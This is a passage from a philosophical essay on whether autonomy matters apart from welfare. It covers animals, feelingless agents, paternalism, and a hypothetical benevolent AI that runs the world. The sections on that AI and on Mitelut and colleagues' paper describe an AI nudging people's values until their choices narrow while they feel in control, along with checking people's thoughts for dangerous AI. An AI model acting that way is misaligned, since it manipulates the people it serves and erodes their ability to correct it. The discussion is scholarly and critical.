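Most animals have desires but show no sign of a capacity to reflect on them, so confining them does not frustrate that capacity. Cochrane compares a horse bred, trained and kept for show-jumping with a human bred, trained and kept for gymnastics. The gymnast loses the chance to plan her own life, which the horse never had. If cruel training harms the horse, it does so through suffering, not loss of liberty. He makes an exception for great apes, whales and dolphins, which may be autonomous, and recommends as a precaution that states ban keeping or using them.

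The same reasoning applies to babies and to people whose disabilities prevent them from reflecting on their desires. Cochrane accepts that they have no intrinsic interest in liberty either, so putting a baby in a nappy does not wrong her. But he points out that they still have interests in avoiding suffering and staying alive.

Some philosophers reply that an animal's life goes well when it lives as its species naturally does, which it can't do in a cage. Cochrane answers that this confuses being a good specimen with having a good life. Stags naturally fight over mates, but the loser may be terribly injured. *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* instead argues against Cochrane that a being needs only the capacity for agency to have an interest in liberty. Pepper points out in *Free as a Bird?* that, if so, people who judge farms and zoos only by their effects on welfare are leaving something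 out.

This dispute is about whether freedom is in itself part of a good life for animals. The proxy claim requires only that freedom usually helps them get other things they need, and Cochrane agrees that it often does. Farm animals in cramped cages have a strong interest in getting out, and polar bears and elephants need large habitats to avoid frustration. But he thinks we can deal with the suffering directly, by regulating how people keep animals, without making freedom a goal.

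Schmidt (2015), in *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom*, replied that we can't provide all those other goods directly, because we often don't know what they are. This is the argument from unknown tastes again, and he thinks it may be even stronger for animals, since we can't ask them what they want. Animals may also find confinement more frightening than we would, because a monkey in a crate, unlike a woman on a crowded train, doesn't know why it is there or when it will get out.

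Schmidt also cites an experiment on dogs by the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier (1967). Two groups of dogs received the same electric shocks, but only one group could press a panel to end the shocks for both. Those dogs recovered quickly, while the others later showed signs of learned helplessness. So control can matter to a creature that has no plans for its life. But tracking only control would miss the pain that the shocks caused in both groups.

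Schmidt's happier example is Tommy, a dog on the street in Santiago where Schmidt lived as a student. A family fed Tommy, but he came and went as he pleased, barked at cars and visited the neighbours. Schmidt believes this freedom gave Tommy better conditions for a good life than pet dogs have without it. He may be right, but one happy dog is weak evidence, and a street full of cars is dangerous for a dog.

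Because we don't know what animals want, we have reason to give them options, but only where they choose better for themselves than we would for them. A dog probably knows better than its owner where it would like to sleep, but it doesn't know that it needs a vaccination, and Cochrane notes that many dogs will eat until they are obese. Schmidt argues only for a presumption in favour of animals' freedom, which the need to relieve suffering can override. Somebody still has to keep track of the suffering to know when it does.

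### Room to move and choose as a proxy

A hen's space is easier to measure than her feelings, so perhaps room to move and choose could stand in for her welfare. Browning and Veit (2021), in *Freedom and Animal Welfare*, consider the link between freedom and welfare in zoos. They chose zoos because keepers usually try to meet animals' needs, so any remaining harm is more likely to come from the loss of freedom.

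Browning and Veit point out that the distance an animal travels in the wild may show only how far it must go to find food, water and shelter. If an enclosure provides all of these, the animal may not want more space. Heini Hediger, an early zoo biologist, observed that wild animals mostly keep to fixed tracks inside territories that their neighbours defend. But some wide-ranging carnivores develop stereotypies (repetitive behaviour such as pacing) in captivity even when keepers meet their other needs, which suggests that space itself matters to them. Extra space may therefore help some species and not others. Browning and Veit conclude that we can find out how freedom affects welfare only by measuring and comparing the welfare of wild and captive animals.

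They also use a broader notion of freedom, taken from the "Five Freedoms" of Britain's Farm Animal Welfare Council. These are freedom from hunger and thirst; from discomfort; from pain, injury and disease; and from fear and distress; and the freedom to behave normally. An inspector who checked all five would learn a lot about how well a hen lives. But four of them are freedoms from something unpleasant, so the inspector would mostly be estimating suffering.

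She can still make some useful comparisons if she checks only how freely the hens can move and choose. A hen that can walk about, perch and go outdoors is probably better off than one that can't, provided both get the same food and protection. Comparisons with wild animals are less reliable, because a wild bird that can fly wherever it likes may also be hungry, ill and in danger. Over centuries, breeders could even remove the link between space and welfare by producing hens that are calm in a cage, or hens whose joints hurt however much room they have.

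### Autonomous agents that feel nothing

The opposite case is an agent that directs its own life but never feels anything good or bad. Mogensen imagines one called Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. He describes four features that he thinks are together enough to make her autonomous, though an agent might be autonomous without them:

- She can decide what to do by rational reflection, and impulses don't simply push her about.
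- Her judgments about what is good and what she ought to do are reasonably accurate and coherent, and she acts on them.
- She is competent at finding out the facts about her options and their likely consequences.
- Nobody has manipulated her in ways that undermine her autonomy, such as by implanting values that she can't shed.

None of these four features is an emotion, mood, pain or pleasure, and Mogensen argues that Artemis could have them all without any such feelings, because she could act on an unemotional judgment that something is worth doing. He then argues that nothing could be good or bad for her if she had no feelings. Hedonists have to agree. He thinks desire theorists should agree too, if the desires that matter to welfare involve some warmth towards their object. Many of the goods on objective lists, such as loving relationships, also involve feelings. The underlying idea is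 that whatever is good for someone must resonate with them, and nothing resonates with Artemis.

Mogensen gives two arguments that we could still wrong Artemis. First, if you secretly put a little meat in your vegan housemate's stew because you are worried about her health, you wrong her even if it does her good, and even if she avoids meat on moral grounds and not for her own benefit. So respecting someone's autonomy involves more than respecting their view of what is good for them, and we could owe the same respect to Artemis. Second, he borrows an example from the philosopher David Chalmers, who imagines "Vulcans", conscious creatures much like us that never feel pleasure or pain. It would be monstrous to kill any number of Vulcans to give a hamster a berry, and Mogensen thinks their autonomy is a good explanation of why.

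The claim that nothing is good for Artemis is open to doubt. Some objective-list theorists count knowledge as good for a person whether or not she has feelings. Mogensen replies that knowledge may require full belief and that Artemis might have only degrees of confidence, but this reply works only if Artemis has a rather unusual mind. Others count rational self-government itself as part of welfare, and he admits that he can't cast doubt on every good of this kind. If these theorists are right, Artemis has some welfare simply because she is autonomous, so she is not an example of autonomy without welfare.

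His argument also assumes that some of our duties to respect people don't derive from concern for their welfare, which a strict utilitarian denies. And it is unclear whether Artemis has any experiences. Philosophers call a creature that is physically just like a human but has no experiences a "zombie". Many people who would never kill a Vulcan think it might be acceptable to destroy a zombie. If a zombie could be autonomous, these people should doubt that autonomy is enough for moral standing. Mogensen tentatively suggests that zombies might not be able to be autonomous, for instance because an agent may need conscious perception to have justified beliefs about the world.

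Even if he is right about Artemis, owing her respect doesn't commit us to wanting more agents like her. He also thinks our duties to help people depend heavily on their welfare. Someone who needs money for food or medicine has a claim on us, but someone who wants it for their church doesn't, even if they care more about their church than about eating.

A longtermist who ranks futures by autonomy might still put a galaxy full of Artemises near the top. If she is using autonomy as a proxy for welfare, this is a mistake, because the galaxy contains no welfare. Mogensen thinks such agents may soon exist. Engineers might build conscious AI systems that have goals but no bodies, and on several theories emotions depend on sensing one's body. But for someone whose main aim is to prevent suffering, overrating that galaxy matters less than overlooking the hens, because nobody in the galaxy is in agony.

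### Agency utilitarianism

Perhaps we could avoid the mismatch by valuing something that hens and Artemis share. In *A Framework for Agency Utilitarianism*, an essay on the forum where WillPearson published his proposal, Pumo suggests that this is agency. Pumo calls the essay "extremely speculative" in its introduction.

According to Pumo, what is good for any agent, whether or not it feels anything, is more agency, which looks to the agent like having more choices, so we should maximise the agency of the whole system of agents. This is different from the sum of what each agent can do alone. If someone took a human being apart and kept every cell alive in its own box, the cells could never do what the human could, however many there were. Connections between agents tend to increase what the system can do, while war and slavery reduce it.

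Pumo asks what this implies for beings with little agency but a great capacity to suffer, and mostly answers by describing how suffering destroys agency. Trauma, chronic pain and severe anxiety limit people's choices, so someone who wants to maximise agency has a strong reason to reduce these conditions, and possibly to abolish suffering altogether. This answer works for people who have many choices to lose. But an animal that is too weak to move and will die within the hour has hardly any choices left, so the answer gives us almost no reason to relieve its agony.

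Pumo condemns factory farming because it violates the animals' autonomy. On this view their suffering is only a sign of that wrong, and breeding animals that feel no pain would not make the farms acceptable. That may be right, but breeding such animals would surely remove a large part of what is wrong with the farms. Pumo also holds that a being's survival matters less in an emergency if the being is easy to copy, and that the more intelligent of two beings normally comes first. These may be reasonable rules for deciding whom to save if one wants to preserve agency, but they are poor guides to suffering, since a hen's pain hurts her just as much however many similar hens there are.

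### The suffering-focused objection

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give special priority to reducing suffering. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) asks us to imagine being offered a hundred dollars on condition that someone undergoes the worst possible torture for an hour. Few people would think it defensible to accept. He then imagines a future population of 10³² people, of whom 99.999999 per cent are extremely happy and the remaining 10²⁴ suffer extremely. He asks whether the happiness of the majority could justify creating the lives of those who suffer. We can also ask whether the majority's freedom could justify creating those lives if the majority were extremely free instead.

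Someone with a suffering-focused view can object that ranking futures by autonomy may lead a longtermist to prefer one in which powerful people cause far more suffering than anyone can cause today. On the Ability View, people become freer as they become able to do more, and some of what they become able to do will hurt others. If the victims are autonomous, their loss of freedom at least lowers the future's score, although such conflicts raise problems of their own. But the suffering of victims with little or no autonomy barely affects the score.

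Factory farming already fits this description. Consumers can buy cheap meat for every meal, farmers can make a living from it, and the animals live in cages. None of this requires anyone to enjoy cruelty. People also leave animals out of arguments about freedom. Schmidt recalls that the German Green Party once recommended that public canteens voluntarily serve only vegetarian food one day a week. Other parties accused it of undermining personal freedom, meaning the diners' freedom.

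The objection doesn't show that freedom makes people treat animals worse overall, because free people can also investigate farms, campaign against them and refuse to buy their products. Which effect is larger is an empirical question. But a longtermist who ranks futures only by human autonomy has no reason to investigate it, because the answer wouldn't change her ranking.

### Counting every being's options

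One reply is to count the options of every sentient being, as Schmidt does when he answers the Green Party's critics. He argues that an animal's freedom not to live in the torturous conditions of a factory farm is plausibly more significant than a person's freedom to eat cheap meat at every meal. If so, people who care about freedom should support stricter laws to protect animals.

Leaving her cage seems to give a hen a more significant freedom than a new canteen menu gives diners, but we can't show this by counting options, since the menu might add more. The hen's freedom seems more significant because the conditions in the cage are torturous, which is a judgment about suffering. Schmidt suggests that a measure of animals' freedom can depend on the needs of each species, since an eagle requires more freedom than a cow. To weigh a hen's options correctly, then, a researcher has to find out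 how much they matter to hens.

Counting every being's options also leads to trouble when people create the animals. The formula in *The Freedom of Future People* adds up g(F) for persons only, but suppose we extend it to hens and let g(F) be the square root of a being's freedom score, F. There are 1,000 people, each with a score of 100. A farm would raise each person's score to 101 and keep 100 hens in cages, each with a score of 1. If the hens would otherwise have lived in a large yard, with a score of 9 each, caging them lowers the total by 2 per hen, or 200. The people add only about 50, so the formula ranks the outcome with the farm as worse.

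But farmers breed hens to cage them. If those hens would never have existed without the farm, each adds 1 point, and the total rises by about 150. Breeding and caging another thousand would raise it further.

Using the average instead of the total would count against the farm, but it would also count against hens that live very well in a large yard, just because they have fewer options than people. A better fix would be to set a level of freedom below which an extra life lowers the total. But to set it sensibly, we have to decide which lives are so bad that it would be better not to create them, which requires an estimate of welfare. The newborn's operation also remains a problem because it leaves her later options unchanged.

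### A limit on severe suffering

Another reply is to set a separate limit on severe suffering, reject any future that exceeds it, and rank the rest by autonomy. This counts the suffering of hens and newborns directly. It also requires less estimation than one might expect, because if the citizens of the managed and open futures are all far from agony, we don't need to know which of them are more content. Severe suffering in creatures like us is also among the easier feelings to forecast.

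A rough estimate of suffering may be enough to judge a future. Suppose the limit is a million beings in severe suffering, and our forecasts could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. A future with a forecast of 1,000 is acceptable, because the true number is at most 100,000, while one with a forecast of a billion is unacceptable, because the true number is at least 10 million. We are unsure only when the forecast is between 10,000 and 100 million.

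For the distant future, a factor of 100 is very optimistic. Vinding cites estimates by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the accessible universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or 10⁶⁰ if human consciousness can run on other material. We would also need to know which beings can suffer. In 2009 Cochrane thought vertebrates very likely can and crustaceans and molluscs probably can't, but in 2022 a British law recognised crabs, lobsters and octopuses as sentient. It may be much harder to tell whether future beings can suffer than it is for these animals.

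It is also hard to say what the limit should be. If it allows one being in a hundred million to live in extreme suffering, it allows all 10²⁴ of the people in Vinding's example. If it is a fixed number, almost any very large population will exceed it, so we would have to reject large futures even if nearly everyone in them were free and happy. If it is zero, the only futures sure to pass are those without feeling, such as an empty universe or a galaxy of Artemises.

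Wherever we set the limit, it doesn't distinguish among futures that stay below it. With a limit of a million, we would prefer a future with 900,000 beings in agony to one with none if people in the first were slightly freer. We could avoid this by letting every additional case of suffering lower a future's score, but then we would again need the full estimate of severe suffering.

A limit is much easier to apply to things people are doing now. Researchers can examine caged hens without forecasting the distant future, and a parliament that bans the cages leaves later generations free to decide nearly everything else.

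## Does autonomy matter when it does not make a life go better?

A future could contain no severe suffering and still leave its inhabitants very little to decide. Welfarists, who hold that only welfare makes an outcome better or worse, would not object to this if everyone lived well. They argue that if freedom is good only for what it brings, we should accept less of it whenever we know that doing so would make people's lives go better.

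A longtermist who uses autonomy as a proxy for welfare should give it no weight as a proxy if she knows exactly how people's lives would go. Similarly, a doctor without a thermometer can check for a fever by feeling a child's forehead, but she doesn't need to once she has taken the child's temperature. Anyone who would still give autonomy some weight must think it matters for another reason.

### The benevolent AI

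WillPearson's critic argued that a single friendly AI in charge of the world would remove WillPearson's reasons for wanting independence from the larger system. It would be very intelligent and have no rivals, so it would probably survive catastrophes. It would treat people as they deserve whether or not it needed their work, and it would not be racist or oppressive. The critic doubted that anyone would want to leave its society, but thought its designers could give people the right to leave if that mattered.

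He gave this as an example of a value that misleads people when conditions change. Someone who still valued independence for its own sake might reject a world where everyone is safe and well.

WillPearson answered partly by doubting that the AI would stay benevolent. Unless it knew everything, it might make an ill-advised change to itself, or parts of it might go wrong like cancers in a body. The critic pointed out that every moral view counts the collapse of civilisation as bad, so people can object to it without giving autonomy any special value. WillPearson also expected any real AI in that position to be morally imperfect, and the critic replied that it might still be no worse than the institutions we have. WillPearson's doubts are reasonable grounds for thinking the case will never arise, but they don't address whether the inhabitants would be missing anything if it did.

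He came closer to that question when he asked how the AI could let people leave if they might build a competitor. The critic suggested letting them go but checking their supercomputers for dangerous AI. WillPearson answered that people under surveillance have not left. When the critic asked why anyone should care about the wish for an unchecked computer, WillPearson asked why we should care about the wish not to have our thoughts checked for "malicious genius", or about freedom at all. The critic would allow even thoughts to be checked, though he noted that some people might mind. He said freedom matters because people like being free and because it keeps society fresh with new ideas. He would have no objection left if people stopped minding and the AI had better ideas.

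WillPearson never directly answered the charge that he had mistaken a means for an end, but a defender can say that something useful can also be valuable in itself. A commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007) observes that pleasure, like pain, is a way of getting us to seek or avoid certain behaviour. If being useful disqualifies autonomy as an end, it should disqualify pleasure too. The critic could reply that anyone who has been in agony knows it is bad, whatever it is for, whereas nobody can feel a lack of control they never knew about. This reply is strong for agony but weaker for the difference between a pleasant life and a slightly more pleasant one, which may be all that separates the AI's world from a free one.

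### What the inhabitants would be missing

A hedonist finds no loss in the AI's world if its inhabitants feel at least as good as free people would. For a desire theorist, the answer depends on what the inhabitants want. The AI can satisfy many wants by doing things for people, but a woman who wants to find a mathematical proof herself doesn't get what she wants when the AI finds it for her. If many people have wants like this, the AI can make their lives go well only by letting them do many things themselves. If nobody does, a desire theorist has no complaint, unless the AI shaped their wants.

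An objective-list theorist can count the missing autonomy as a loss of welfare, but other gains may outweigh it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a free life is worth 5 for its health, friendship and pleasure and another 2 for its autonomy. A life under the AI that is worth 8 without any autonomy is still better. So even if autonomy is part of welfare, it may have to be sacrificed when people would be better off overall with less of it.

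### The experience machine

The best-known argument that people want more than good feelings is in the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, convinced that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would have reasons not to plug in, because we want to do things, not just experience doing them, and to be a certain kind of person. If he is right, hedonists are wrong about what people want, and perhaps also about what is good for them.

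One reply is that people refuse to enter an experience machine because of status quo bias, a tendency to prefer whatever they already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the example. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along, and to choose between staying and returning to their real lives. The share who chose to stay was 46 per cent when he told them nothing about those lives, 87 per cent when they would return to a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when they would return to life as a rich artist in Monaco.

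If contact with reality mattered to people above everything else, nearly all of them would have left, even for the prison. So part of people's reluctance to plug in may come from attachment to the life they already have. The results don't vindicate hedonism either. When told nothing about the life outside, about half the students gave up a familiar life for an unknown one, even though status quo bias would favor staying. Some who stayed may also have cared more about the people and projects they knew than about their own feelings. The samples were small, and students imagining a choice may not know what they would actually do.

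The experience machine is also a poor test of whether autonomy matters. Nozick's customers choose their own experiences and come out every two years to choose again, so they have more say over their lives than people in the managed future. But they lack contact with the world. Under the benevolent AI, people could have real friends and do real work without directing their own lives. So someone could consistently refuse the machine and accept the AI.

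Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, gives examples that come closer to autonomy. He recalls the futurist Greg Stock predicting that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that the real thing could not compete. Yudkowsky replied that he would not take them. He also says that he judges a future partly by whether people reached their happy states through their own efforts. He would think less of the same outcome if someone had secretly arranged everything, even if nobody in it ever found out.

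He argues that he can want freedom for more than the happiness it brings, because an action can have a consequence without being done only for that consequence. If he gets a headache while writing and takes a painkiller, he values the relief, but relief may not be the main reason he took it. Someone who claims that happiness is all anyone values would have to show that it is the only consequence that ever counts.

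However, Yudkowsky doesn't value freedom in isolation. He says that everything he can think of that he values involves people and their experiences somewhere, and that he would not value beautiful pictures on a screen in a closed room if nobody ever saw them. Besides freedom, he also values art, science, love and friendship. So he would still need to know how people will feel before he could rank two futures.

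A hedonist can also try to explain away the puppet-master intuition. In ordinary life, people who secretly arrange other people's lives seldom do it to benefit them, so we may go on distrusting the puppet master even when we are told not to. Yudkowsky's examples bear mainly on whether we want the future to contain free people, which is a separate question from whether freedom is good for those people.

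### Wall and Hurka on having a real choice

The philosopher Steven Wall takes up the second in *Autonomy and Options*. He treats autonomy as an objective part of well-being, so having it makes a person better off in one respect whether or not she values it. He acknowledges that he assumes this without argument, but some of his examples support it. He imagines someone who has few or no significant options but happens to be living the life they would choose. They are satisfied, yet they have no control over whether they get to live that way. If we think this life is missing something, we think living on one's own terms takes more than being content with how one lives. The inhabitants of the AI's world could all be in this position.

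He also imagines that you weigh several options and choose one, then learn that it was the only one you had. You got what you would have chosen anyway, but you might still feel that your choice lacked something. Wall cites the philosopher Thomas Hurka to explain what was missing. A person who chooses among several options makes one of them real and prevents the others from becoming real. A woman who becomes a teacher when she could have been a doctor or a farmer has determined both that she is a teacher and that she is neither of the others. If teaching was the only career open to her, she has determined only that she is a teacher. On Hurka's view, having real alternatives therefore makes her more widely active in the world.

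This explains how options can matter to someone who will never take them up, which most of the measures based on the best option on a menu could not explain. But rejecting options can't always matter equally. If it did, a man who picked one wallpaper out of ten thousand would have achieved far more than a woman who picked one career out of three. Hurka's defenders have to say that rejecting worthwhile options matters more, so they must judge which options are worthwhile.

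Many people live without much autonomy and don't seem to miss it. Wall thinks that the Old Order Amish, a traditional Christian community, do not offer their members enough options for autonomy. If he is right, each of them lacks something good, however content they are with their faith, work and families. He can add that other goods may make up for it, but some readers will doubt that the Amish lack anything they need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that attempts to spell out the conditions of autonomy invite this kind of doubt about whether it is an unqualified value for everyone.

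On Wall's view, if people freely voted to let the AI run their lives, the handover would be voluntary, but the vote would not make their later lives autonomous. Wall distinguishes living autonomously, which means continuing to make one's own decisions, from living a life that one once chose autonomously. He takes the distinction from discussions of John Stuart Mill, who compared polygamous marriage to slavery for women although he believed that they entered it freely. Wall thinks well-being depends on continuing to decide, because a person who signs away her later choices loses something each time she could have made one. Ordinary marriages and careers also close off options, but they leave enough for a person to go on directing her life.

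Wall is less troubled than Yudkowsky by who or what limits people's options. He thinks unjust interference by a spouse or employer does extra harm because it spoils an important relationship. When a large, impersonal state interferes, he thinks this extra harm is vanishingly small, so even unjust laws can be treated much like natural obstacles to living on one's own terms. On this view, an AI that openly closed a mountain road would reduce people's autonomy about as much as a landslide would. An AI that secretly steered people would be different, since Wall agrees that someone under another's manipulative control isn't living on his own terms.

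### Raz's restriction

Raz holds that autonomy is valuable only when people use it in pursuit of the good, and that people need only morally acceptable options to be autonomous. If he is right, an AI that removed only wicked options would not take away anything people need to be autonomous. WillPearson, by contrast, thought many actions should be physically possible even if they are not morally allowed, with education and incentives to discourage misuse. He gave the legitimate uses of guns as a reason.

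Raz applies his restriction to pointless activities too, such as counting pebbles on a beach. A man who wants to do this must think there is something good about it, Raz argues, and since there isn't, he has no real interest in being able to do it. Wall thinks this is substantially correct, with two reservations. The man might benefit simply from getting what he wants, if that has value. Hurka's view also suggests that even a worthless option can be useful if the man deliberately turns it down for something better.

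Wall disagrees with Raz about options that are immoral but not worthless. He discusses Bernard Williams's partly fictional version of the painter Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Leaving them is wrong, but painting is worth doing, and Gauguin has built his life around it. Wall concludes that being able to go is in Gauguin's interest, because it lets him live on his own terms. Gauguin still has no claim on others to provide or protect the option, since nobody is entitled to wrong others. If Wall is right, an AI that prevented every wrong act would sometimes prevent people from living the lives that matter most to them.

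Anyone who accepts even a mild version of Raz's restriction cannot rank futures by autonomy alone. In a world of highly autonomous torturers, for example, their autonomy would count for little or nothing. A longtermist would have to find out what a future's inhabitants pursue and judge whether it is worthwhile before deciding how much their autonomy counts. That is more work than counting their options, and probably not much less than estimating their welfare.

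### Letting people choose what counts

Many philosophers see autonomy as something to respect rather than a good to be added up. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *normative dimensions of autonomy* describes how a general right to act on one's own judgment can ground duties not to coerce, manipulate or paternalistically interfere with people. On this view, someone who imposed the benevolent AI on an unwilling population would wrong them even if they ended up better off. But a duty of respect still doesn't give us a way to rank futures.

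Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, tries to give people's own judgment a place in a theory that ranks outcomes. He starts with a dilemma for anyone who defines well-being by preferences. Suppose you would rather save 10,000 acres of rainforest than get a boost to your career. If everything you prefer counts towards your well-being, saving the forest is better for you, and nobody can knowingly sacrifice their well-being for a cause. If some preferences don't count, well-being leaves out part of what you care about, and a government or AI that promotes only your well-being may ignore what matters most to you.

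Sobel proposes an autonomy principle: each person should decide which of her concerns get moral weight when others take her into account, provided that she is well informed and understands how her weight will be combined with everyone else's. She doesn't decide how much weight she has. To illustrate what it is like to have this choice overridden, Sobel describes a waiter who asks what you want to eat. You say salad. He asks what you would want if health didn't matter, and you say ice cream, so he brings you ice cream and says he is only giving you what you wanted.

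The principle can reverse a welfarist's verdict on the AI. Suppose the AI offers to run a town of 100 people, and each of them would be slightly better off if it did. Everyone's concerns get equal weight. If only welfare counts, all 100 people count in favour of the AI. Now suppose that 70 of them, knowing all this, would rather have their weight count towards running the town themselves. On Sobel's principle, the count is then 70 to 30 against the AI. The 70 need only care about governing themselves, whether or not it is good for them.

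The economist Amartya Sen objects that an idealist who is ready to sacrifice his own well-being for a cause does not thereby make it all right for everyone else to ignore it. If he put all his weight on the cause, the autonomy principle would seem to let others starve him as long as the cause did well. Sobel accepts that this is a powerful objection and suggests that basic needs should always count, and that each person should decide what else counts. He thinks this handles the example better than counting all of a person's well-being would, since others don't need to worry about an idealist's access to great coffee if he doesn't. He also notes that some people leave out their own needs because their society has taught them that they don't matter. In such cases we can question whether the choice is really theirs.

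With that amendment, the principle resembles a limit on severe suffering that lets people govern themselves within it. It also depends on people being able to say what they care about. Hens and people who don't exist yet can't do this, so a longtermist would have to forecast future people's considered priorities, which is no easier than forecasting what they will enjoy. The principle is more useful as advice to whoever holds power when those people are alive, because they can ask them what they care about.

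### Does well-being require agency?

Asking people may not be enough if the system that asks can also change their answers. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that an AI could do exactly what people intend and still leave them with less and less control. An AI that has to satisfy people's goals can solve the hard problems they set, or it can make their goals simpler and easier to satisfy. Since people can feel in control when they aren't, they may approve of each step. The researchers therefore want AI systems to protect human agency as an objective separate from what people happen to want.

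They illustrate the danger with simulations of a person who repeatedly chooses among four actions. The actions have equal average rewards, and the value of each drifts at random. Without an AI, the person keeps choosing all four. In another version, an AI recommends the action it thinks the person values most and raises that action's value by 1/200 of the size of the random changes. After many rounds, the person chooses the same action almost every time.

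Such a small push can matter because it accumulates, while random steps mostly cancel out. Roughly, 10,000 random steps of typical size 1 will typically move a value about 100 from where it began, and a push of 0.005 that always favoured the same action would add up to 50 over the same period. The simulation therefore makes the mechanism plausible, but it is weak evidence of how strongly real AI systems would influence people, because the researchers chose the size of the push and built in its tendency to reinforce itself. They also found that a firm limit on the AI's influence over values preserved the person's choices, a result they call trivial.

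The simulated person also ends up with much more reward than without the AI, because the AI raised the value of the action they keep choosing. If reward stands for welfare, the person is better off despite having less agency. Mitelut and colleagues regard the loss of options as catastrophic, but a hedonist could consider the same result a success.

To call it a harm, they need their premise that well-being requires agency. They define a person's agency as

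F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₙ),

where each g is a goal available to the person and f scores how much it would contribute to long-term well-being and how able the person is to achieve it. They include only goals that promote well-being. With this definition, a loss of agency is automatically a loss of opportunities for well-being, so the premise is partly true by stipulation. It doesn't follow that people need control over their lives in the ordinary sense. If an AI gave someone one superb goal in place of ten mediocre ones, the sum could go up. The researchers notice this and add a penalty for lost goals, but the penalty itself needs a justification, and the definition doesn't provide one.

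Mitelut and colleagues also appeal to the needs that self-determination theory describes. But in an appendix they argue that people can feel that these needs are met while having very little real control. Enslaved people can feel close to one another, competent at forced work and autonomous in choosing among the few things their masters allow. Mitelut and colleagues use this argument to warn that our psychological needs won't protect our real agency. The argument also weakens their premise, because if feeling autonomous is enough to meet the need, evidence that people have the need doesn't show that they need actual control. In a footnote they allow that a truly safe AI that chose people's goals for them might promote well-being better than one that pursued the goals people chose.

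The premise is therefore true if autonomy belongs on the list of things that are good for people, and doubtful otherwise. An objective-list theorist like Wall can accept it, at least as a claim about one part of well-being. A hedonist has no reason to accept it. A desire theorist will accept it only for people who want control, or who would want it if nobody had manipulated their desires.

Mitelut and colleagues have a better argument that doesn't depend on the premise. They consider the objection that giving up some capacities for a safer life is natural, as when single cells became parts of larger organisms. They reply by asking who would have the authority to decide this for everyone, and whether it could ever be safe to hand over nearly all control to a technology whose abilities have no known upper limit. An AI that protected people at first might later stop, and only people who had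 kept some control could correct it. A welfarist can accept this as a reason to preserve autonomy, but only while she is unsure about the AI.

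## When may a choice be overridden for the chooser's own good?

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good is never a sufficient reason. He was rejecting paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good.

### Knowing best and having the right

One of Mill's arguments is that each of us cares more about our own well-being than almost anyone else does, and that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than an outsider can. Lawmakers have to rely on general presumptions about what is good for people, which may be false or, even if true, may not fit a particular case. Mill adds that the public often forbids what it dislikes without considering what is good for others.

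As in the argument about city and farm life, we should let people choose if they are more likely than we are to pick the life that suits them. Mill gives reasons to think they usually are, but there are exceptions. A patient knows how much her leg hurts, but her surgeon is better able to predict what will happen to it. The research on affective forecasting found that people can also be wrong about how they will feel in two months, even if they know exactly how they feel today.

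The philosopher Sarah Conly defends coercive paternalism in *Against Autonomy*. In his review of the book, Gerald Dworkin notes that Mill said only that people care more than anyone else about their own interests and know their own feelings and circumstances best, not that they are the best judges of those interests. Dworkin thinks Mill may also have assumed that people are best at choosing the means to their ends, and he agrees with Conly that this assumption is false.

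Mill has another argument, which such evidence can't refute. He writes that a person's own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", whether or not it is best in itself. Powers (1975), in *Autonomy and the Legal Control of Self-Regarding Conduct*, connects this with human dignity. People who choose their own plan of life use abilities they would not need if others chose for them, however well. If this gives people a right to choose, they keep that right even when they are mistaken. A surgeon, for example, would have no right to operate on a patient who refused, even if she were certain the patient would regret refusing.

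If people usually know their own interests best, giving them more say should make their lives go better, which supports using autonomy as a proxy for welfare. The claim that people have a right to choose gives no reason to expect that improvement.

### Soft and hard paternalism

In *On Liberty*, Mill imagines an officer who sees a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, the officer may seize him and turn him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If a fall is possible but not certain, the officer should warn him and let him go, since only the man can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated to think. He would also let the law require warning labels on poisons, because any buyer would want to know what is in the bottle.

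This is close to what philosophers now call soft paternalism. Soft paternalists interfere with a choice only if it is uninformed or involuntary, or temporarily while they find out whether it is. Hard paternalists will also override informed and voluntary choices.

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the best-known defence of allowing only soft paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986). He held that when people choose in ignorance, in panic or under threat, the choice is not really theirs, so preventing it is like protecting them from somebody else. But if a man voluntarily risks his own life, "it belongs to him and to no one else", in words Arneson quotes in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. Malm (2005) explains in *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* that Feinberg treats competent adults as sovereign over their own affairs, so the state may not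 coerce them in those affairs for their own good.

Feinberg would let a choice stand if it is voluntary enough, and he requires it to be more voluntary when the harm is greater or harder to reverse. We can let a man buy an ugly hat on impulse, but if he wants to drink something that will blind him, we should first make sure that he knows it will, is sober and has thought about it.

On this view, later regret does not count against a choice. Arneson's example is young adults who take up smoking because it suits their image of themselves, though they know that older people tend to regret starting. If their choice is voluntary enough, a soft paternalist can't ban cigarettes to protect their older selves, just as she can't cancel a debt because the borrower will later think it unwise. Anyone whose main concern is suffering will find this hard to accept, since the older self is the one who will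 get cancer. Feinberg would let the state protect other people from the smoker, including later generations, but not the smoker's own later self.

Arneson thinks no right against paternalism can be absolute, because such a right protects our interest in running our own lives, and some interference hardly affects that interest. A theocracy that dictates nearly every important choice damages it severely, while a seat-belt law barely affects it and may save the driver's life. Arneson calls it "fanaticism" to insist on the right in every case. He also asks why Feinberg lets governments tax cigarettes to discourage smoking but gives the smoker's health no weight when they consider a ban. Feinberg replies that criminal punishment coerces people more severely than a tax and also condemns them. That difference would justify requiring a stronger reason for a ban, but not ignoring the smoker's health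 altogether.

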